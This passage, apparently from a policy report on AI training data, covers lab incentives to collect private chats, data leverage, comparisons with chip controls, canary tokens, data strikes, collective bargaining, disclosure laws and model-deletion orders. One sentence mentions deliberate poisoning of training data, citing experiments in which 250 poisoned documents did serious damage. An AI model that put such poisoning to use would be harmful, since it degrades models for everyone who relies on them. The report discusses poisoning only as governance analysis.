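| **A collects** | A 90, B 70 | A 80, B 80 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A earns more by holding back too. If A expects B to collect, A should also collect, because it would earn $80 million instead of $70 million. Both then earn less than if both had held back, although neither acted foolishly. With these numbers, A should collect if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to collect.

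Scarcity makes the data more valuable and restraint more fragile. Let s be the business, in millions of dollars, that a lone collector takes from its rival. A should hold back only if the probability that B collects is below

(40 − s) / 20

At s = 30 this is 50%, and at s = 36 it is 20%. When s is above 40, each lab collects data regardless of what it expects the other to do, so even complete trust between them wouldn't help.

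A common rule could get the labs to hold back again. If s is 30, an expected fine of more than $10 million makes holding back the better choice for each lab in every case. If scarcity raises s to 45, the expected fine has to exceed $25 million, so a fine that worked when text was plentiful can become too small. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor, including foreign ones. A private agreement between the labs would be harder to enforce and might break competition law.

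Customers who pay for privacy would have the same effect. If they are worth an extra $15 million to any lab that holds back, A earns $85 million by holding back while B collects, compared with $80 million if A collects too. Business customers already have this influence, but people with free accounts don't.

Good substitutes may be the easiest remedy, because they require no agreement. If synthetic data reduces what the private chats add, so that s falls below 20, neither lab collects the chats, for commercial reasons alone. The example is simplified. Real labs can't observe each other's training data, which makes suspicion more likely, and in this example suspicion alone is enough to make both labs collect.

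### How long a data advantage lasts

Additional data usually brings diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti cite research on Amazon in which sales forecasts for a product improved only with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so halving the error would take four times as many weeks. Data on more products in the same category hardly helped. Another study they cite found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept their logs for less time.

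The cycle in which users improve a product and the better product attracts more users may also be weak. With η at 0.06, as in their main example, a firm that hires 10% more workers produces 10.7% more, and only 0.7 points of that increase come from the extra data. A chatbot probably depends on data more than an average firm does, but the same logic applies.

The labs' track records support the same conclusion. Anthropic builds frontier models without owning a search engine or a social network, while Meta's enormous platforms haven't put it ahead. Chinese developers have neither Googlebot nor ChatGPT's users, yet their models have trailed the US frontier by only about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a newcomer can start from one without collecting the data used to train it. Just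 Security attributes the remaining gap partly to chips, since the US has about 74% of the world's high-end chip capacity and China has 14%.

A seven-month lead is still long enough to win customers, and the followers may be keeping up partly through distillation. If so, the leaders' data does give them an advantage, but followers can copy some of it by training on the output of the leaders' products. The bans and hidden reasoning of 2026 will test this. If Chinese models fall further behind without losing access to chips, distillation was probably a large part of how they kept up, and data advantages will last longer than they have so far.

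## Whether control of data gives power over frontier training

If labs are short of human data, the people who control it may be able to demand more than money. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for the influence a group gains over a technology company by withholding data the company depends on, or by giving that data to a competitor. A union or a government might try to use this influence to decide what goes into a frontier model, or which safety tests its developer must run.

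The argument that data gives this kind of power has five premises:

1. Frontier training needs certain data.
2. Identifiable parties control that data.
3. Those parties can withhold it or attach conditions.
4. They can detect breaches.
5. Labs have no good substitute.

It needs all five. A publisher that owns an essential archive has no power over a lab that can copy the archive unnoticed.

### Testing the premises

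Frontier training requires human text in bulk but seldom requires a particular archive. A lab that loses access to one newspaper can train on another's coverage of the same events. Control of an archive gives more power when a lab needs data for narrow skills, such as interpreting clinical research, or news that is only hours old.

Some of this material is clearly under someone's control. A company can decide whether to sell its old emails, and a few publishers own much of the medical literature. Ordinary web pages, though, have millions of owners, who would have to act together to withhold them, and labs already hold their own users' chats. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite an estimate that foundation models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, with most of the rest in private databases or behind logins. Private owners could therefore withhold a lot of data, though much of it may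 be useless for training.

Data owners can withhold only what labs don't already have. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 protected its later articles, but copies of the earlier ones remain in labs' archives and in Common Crawl. A licence can set conditions on how data is used, but it binds only the company that signed it.

Breaches are hard to detect. A website's owner can see from its records which crawlers visited, but not which pages ended up in a training set. Much of what the public knows about the books that Anthropic and Meta downloaded came out in lawsuits, long after the training.

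The premise that data is hard to replace is weakest for ordinary text, because a lab can train on the same text more than once, rewrite it, or train on a rival model's answers. The premise holds better for recent news and for workplace knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Data compared with computing hardware

Governments already use another input to AI as a means of control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why hardware suits this purpose and rate it against data on four properties:

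| Property | Computing hardware | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable: outsiders can find out who has it | High | Low |
| Excludable: its holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
| Quantifiable: a regulator can measure it | High | Medium |
| Supplied by few companies | High | Low |

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with its own cooling. By contrast, 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

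Access to text is harder to control than access to chips, because any number of labs can train on copies of the same text, and once a copy is online its owner can hardly get it back. Two labs can't use the same chip at the same time, and a cloud provider can disconnect a customer.

A regulator can count chips and look up their speed. It can also count tokens, but the count doesn't distinguish a page of spam from a page of laboratory instructions.

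The biggest difference between AI chips and text is that the supply of chips is far more concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML sells, and no company has a comparable position in text.

These ratings describe data in general, and some archives would score better. Before its sale, Spirit Airlines' archive had one owner and a detailed inventory, and a court had to approve the buyer, which gave the flight attendants' union a chance to object. Such chances are brief, because after delivery the seller can't see what the buyer does with its copy.

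*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recommends combining data-based rules with oversight of hardware, because computing power shows that training took place but not what the model trained on. A regulator could find large training runs by their chips, then require the developer to account for the data.

### The case for data-based tools

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make the most developed case for using data this way. They argue that data law has focused on harm to consumers and creators, such as privacy breaches and copyright infringement, and has neglected how data could help control dangerous abilities in models. They accept that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, but think regulators could still act at several points between the people who produce data and the labs that train on it. They develop five proposals.

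To detect unauthorised training, data owners could hide unique strings, called canary tokens, in their material. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, puts one in its archive and keeps the other 999 secret. After a lab releases a model, the publisher checks the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model wasn't trained on the archive, the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability.

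In practice, the publisher needs access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. A model also rarely memorises a string that appears only once in its training data. Repeating the string would make memorisation more likely, but would also make the string easier for the lab's cleaning software to find and remove.

Hausenloy and colleagues also want developers to filter malicious content out of training data. The later *Deep Ignorance* experiments support this by showing that a filter can keep a small model from learning a dangerous subject. But filtering depends on the lab's cooperation and gives outside data owners no power.

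Their other three proposals are mandatory reports on datasets, better security for datasets and for the programs that generate them, and identity checks on the customers of data vendors. An identity check might stop an unknown buyer from commissioning a thousand tasks on growing viruses, but a well-known lab would pass it.

Later replies are more doubtful that control of data gives power over frontier training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers whether a shortage of data could give regulators a new point of control. It suggests that developers might have to report training on very large or sensitive datasets and submit the resulting models for testing, with stricter rules for models specialised in biology. It concludes that regulating key data sources could give significant leverage in particular fields, but that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to frontier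 progress because synthetic data is improving.

Thakur and Hausenloy, who wrote the original proposal with a third author, later warned in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may undermine controls on both data and computing power. They also see uses for it in governance, such as training models to resist attacks and reinforcing desired values.

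*The Conscience Fallacy* is more optimistic about enforcement. It agrees that data is hard to police but argues that its use in large training runs is not, because those runs need so many chips. That helps a regulator with the power to inspect data centres, which a novelist or a publisher doesn't have.

### What a mass withdrawal would cost a lab

The scaling law gives a rough idea of what owners could achieve by withdrawing ordinary text. Suppose a lab plans to train on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3-70B used, and loses a random tenth before it starts. Under the original fit, the part of the loss due to limited data is

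410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of tokens. This is 0.0840 for 15 trillion tokens and 0.0865 for 13.5 trillion, so the predicted loss rises by about 0.0025.

Even that may be too high. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original paper had rounded its exponent too much. The unrounded exponent of 0.2849 gives an increase of 0.0022, and their own refit gives 0.0012. The table shows what happens if owners withdraw more:

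| Share of the 15 trillion tokens withdrawn | Rise in loss, original fit | Rise in loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

After February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models on its own code fell by about 0.156 per year. At that rate, a lab would need about six days to make up for losing a tenth of its text, even under the original fit. Losing half would set it back six weeks, and losing nine-tenths about six months. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measured loss on code and split text into tokens differently.

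The lab could also compensate with a larger model. Under the refit, a model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 11% more parameters to make up for the missing tenth of its tokens. Training would take about the same computing power because the larger model would process fewer tokens, but the model would cost roughly a tenth more to operate.

The calculation extrapolates 30-fold, because it applies the formula to 15 trillion tokens and the original experiments used at most about 500 billion. The refit's constants are also uncertain. The formula assumes that the lab trains on each token once, so it overstates the damage to a lab that can train on the remaining text more than once. A lab whose model is already too large for its text would need to add more parameters than other labs to make up for the missing tenth.

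The most important limit is that a random tenth of the data contains a little of everything, so removing it doesn't show the effect of removing a whole subject. Suppose all the text on one medical specialty, 0.01% of the total, disappears, and the model's loss on that subject rises by a full point. Its average loss rises by only 0.0001, 1/25 of the increase from removing a random tenth. The model might become useless to specialists in that field while its overall score hardly changed.

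An experiment with real refusals found the same pattern. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This also removed pages that crawlers had collected before the owners objected, about 8% of the tokens in all. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version:

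| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5% |
| Without sites that refuse crawlers | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The differences are too small to be meaningful. The model trained without news sites did no worse even on questions about political claims, where news should help. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because other sites republish the articles. They found long passages matching The New York Times in 0.35% of documents before filtering and 0.27% after.

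Respecting refusals hurt performance more in some areas. The compliant models were worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead them. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues continued training a compliant model, with and without medical pages whose owners had refused. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. After 100 billion tokens, they had made no clear difference.

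These models were tiny by frontier standards, and Fan and colleagues say the gap may widen with larger models or more refusals. Still, the experiment and the calculation both indicate that data owners gain little leverage by withdrawing ordinary text. They have more leverage with material that is rare, recent or necessary for a skill customers want.

### Data strikes and redirected contributions

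Vincent and colleagues describe a data strike as a group of people withholding or deleting their data to weaken a company's technology. The group could stop using a service, block its tracking or use privacy law to have old records erased. It could also target one part of the service. For example, comedy fans could delete their film ratings to worsen a streaming company's comedy recommendations.

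Small data strikes do little damage because training data has diminishing returns. By the earlier estimate, the average ChatGPT user writes about 67,000 tokens a year, so 22 million users would have to withhold everything they write for a year to remove 1.5 trillion tokens. Even if OpenAI's entire training set were 15 trillion tokens, the predicted damage from losing those 1.5 trillion would be the 0.0025 calculated above.

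People who strike by withholding their data from a recommendation system also suffer most from the strike, because the system learns less about their own tastes. A chatbot user who switches off training loses almost nothing, since the model still learns from everyone else. It is therefore easy to join a strike against a chatbot, but the strikers' absence also does little harm to the model.

Vincent and colleagues think people often do better to give their data to a competitor, which they call conscious data contribution, than to withhold it. Suppose the strikers give their 1.5 trillion tokens to a small lab that has 1.5 trillion of its own. Under the scaling law's original fit, the small lab's loss falls by 0.028, about 11 times as much as the large lab's rises. But the small lab still needs chips and customers before it can threaten the large one.

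They also discuss deliberate data poisoning. A small group can do serious damage this way, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed. But it may be illegal, and it would make the model worse or more dangerous for people outside the dispute.

The closest thing to a successful strike is websites refusing crawlers. According to the document from the US search case, refusals removed 80 billion tokens from Google's training data. That is about half a per cent of 15 trillion tokens, and nothing suggests that the loss made Gemini noticeably weaker or safer. As of December 2026, no organised user strike or campaign to redirect data is known to have altered a frontier training run.

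### Collective bargaining

Data owners could have more influence if they negotiated together. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the old economic problem that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Producers have traditionally earned money by restricting access, for instance through copyright or secrecy. AI weakens those restrictions because a company can extract the value of a text without selling copies of it. The profits then go to the few companies that can process information on a huge scale, and other people have less reason to produce information.

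One proposed remedy is for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool the rights to their information and appoint an organisation to negotiate payment, reports on how companies use the data, and limits on what the resulting models may do. Its proponents urge people concerned about AI safety to support this. They argue that it would spread power more widely and that labs that worked closely with data producers would understand their own systems better. Nobody has tested these predictions on a frontier model.

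Competition law is an obstacle to collective bargaining over data. US antitrust law exempts ordinary bargaining by employees' unions, but independent writers or publishers who agree on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want competition authorities to clarify which joint ventures are legal and to create exemptions if necessary.

A coalition also depends on its members not selling separately. Suppose 100 news outlets report an election result and each independently has a 5% chance of selling its own articles. The chance that all 100 hold out is only 0.6%, and a lab needs just one of them to get the result. If three companies own the only good archives on a subject, the chance that all three hold out, at the same 5% risk, is 86%. Collective bargaining therefore suits specialised material with few owners better than facts that anyone can report.

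Vincent, Prewitt and Li prefer their proposed coalition to regulation alone because large AI companies have political influence and national laws don't cover foreign labs. The same objections apply to their plan, which depends on governments changing competition law and on foreign labs respecting the coalition's terms.

So far, the clearest gains have gone to existing unions. Journalists at Le Monde won a share of its licensing revenue, and the flight attendants' union obtained stricter privacy terms in the Spirit sale. Those terms limited what Google received, and so what it could train on, but they didn't give the attendants a say in what Google's agents would learn from the rest. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe unions formed to bargain over data as nascent.

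### Data trusts

A data trust is an organisation that looks after people's data and decides on their behalf who may use it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) examines several that artists have set up. It distinguishes between control over storage (where the files are and who can open them), circulation (licences, payment and withdrawal) and learning (including both the training and the resulting model).

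The TRANSFER Data Trust began in 2023, when a gallery dissolved and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, with copies spread among the other members. The members vote every quarter on who manages the trust, and they share a commission on sales. Members can withdraw a work from the archive but have no equivalent way to remove it from a model already trained on it.

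The Choral Data Trust, set up with the Serpentine gallery in London, reached the stage of training a model. Fifteen British choirs helped build a dataset for an exhibition, with a data steward and legal advisers. The choirs consented to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

Perry and colleagues conclude that artists have established control over storage and circulation but not over the trained model. None of their examples is known to have affected a frontier training run, and all are far smaller than a frontier lab's suppliers. The examples show, however, that consent can work when a few hundred people know what they are contributing to.

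### Disclosure laws

People can't object to the use of their data if they don't know about it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped text, but not for a list of individual works. A large newspaper may therefore be named in a summary, but a novelist probably won't be. The Commission's power to fine providers was due to begin in August 2026.

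California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the law, which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering at least twelve topics. These include whether the data contains personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

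Elon Musk's xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also claimed violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

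xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute filed a brief on 22 July in support of greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). The group also objected that xAI was claiming trade secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that xAI had taken from others.

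Scarcity gives labs more reason to resist such laws. Competitors learn little from a lab's list of sources if everyone trains on the same free web pages, but they may use the list to find the seller of an unusual archive that improves the lab's model.

Disclosure helps with detection but doesn't let anyone withhold data. A lab might avoid a source it would be embarrassed to list, but by December 2026 no frontier developer was known to have changed a training run because of either law. China goes further by requiring training data to come from lawful sources, as *The Conscience Fallacy* notes. The rule restricts the data itself, but its effect depends on whether officials can find out where a lab's data came from.

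### Orders to delete models

A regulator can also order a company to delete a model it has already trained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. It later imposed similar orders on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. Vincent and colleagues see such orders as essential to data strikes in which people delete their old data. Without them, a company can erase the records but keep what its model learned from them, a practice they call data laundering.

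The power of a deletion order, unlike that of the other levers, doesn't depend on how much the data helped. Suppose a lab unlawfully adds an archive that makes up 0.1% of its text. The lab would hardly have noticed if the owner had withheld the archive, but an order from a regulator to delete the model would force it to repeat the training run. The computing alone costs about $700 million by the earlier estimate, and the lab would lose revenue in the meantime. Even a 1% chance of such an order has an expected cost of at least $7 million, which may well be more than the archive is worth.

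The severity of the penalty also makes it less likely, because a court may hesitate to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use over a small part of its training data. The court would also have to decide what to do about newer models trained on that model's output. If the developer has published the model's parameters, other people will keep their copies.

As of December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have ordered the deletion of a frontier language model. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but not Claude. The New York Times asked in its complaint for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles, and that case was still undecided in November. Even if the newspaper wins, the court could award damages instead of ordering the models destroyed.

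### Terms that owners can demand

Efforts to control data have so far mostly won money or privacy protections. Authors received about $3,100 a book, Spirit's workers had their medical files left out of the sale, and HarperCollins' licence limits how much of a book a model may repeat. None of these terms requires a lab to test its model for dangerous abilities, delay a release or stop training.

Under the rule V > P + K + X, owners would struggle to get such terms. In the earlier example, after cleaning and legal risk, an archive worth $8 million to a lab left at most $3 million for its owner, in money or in any other form. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, delaying it by a week would cost about $19 million. A lab would therefore forgo the archive rather than accept such a delay, even if the owner asked for no money.

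A lab would accept a condition that expensive only if the data were worth far more and had no substitute. Owners would also have to want safety enough to give up revenue for it, and a newspaper that needs the income may prefer a higher fee. If an owner did insist on the condition, a competing archive with fewer conditions would get the contract.

Control over data can affect safety more directly when the data itself is dangerous. If a few laboratories hold the only detailed measurements of what makes certain viruses more infectious, they can keep every AI developer from training on those measurements. Like the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, this would keep dangerous information out of training data, but it wouldn't depend on each developer's cooperation. The laboratories would have to restrict access before the measurements were published, and a model could still work out some of the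 same facts by other means.

### Governing the trained model as well

Perry and colleagues argue that governance should cover the trained model as well as the data. They criticise how companies present federated learning, a method in which devices such as phones train a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Google uses it for its Gboard keyboard. Because the company owns the finished model, a system like this can keep people's data on their phones and protect their privacy without giving them any say over the model they helped train.

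One proposal would let contributors set terms for who may adapt, share or withdraw a model. CC Signals, a set of labels from Creative Commons, is an existing attempt at this. An author can use the labels to ask that any model trained on a work be released openly, but developers can ignore the request.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a technical reason for data rules to cover models too. Because people have extracted training text from ChatGPT, the paper describes a model as a container of data as well as a function. Rules that cover only datasets would miss private records that a model has memorised.

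*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises rules that single out the largest models, arguing that the link between size and danger is outdated. It recommends that regulators assess models and data together. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that data should come first, since a small model can match a larger one if its training data is specific enough, and new data can override a model's safeguards.

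Contributors would find it difficult to govern a model at frontier scale. The contributors to a large training set include nearly everyone who has written on the web, and most are unidentified, so they could not easily meet and vote as fifteen choirs can. People who contributed no data also have an interest in how the model behaves, since someone could use it to help empty their bank accounts. A public regulator can represent both groups, and it can test a model for dangerous abilities without owning any of its training data.

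The United States briefly had a rule that considered both data and computing power. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The type of data thus determined how much computing power triggered the reporting requirement, and the government could estimate that computing power from the chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
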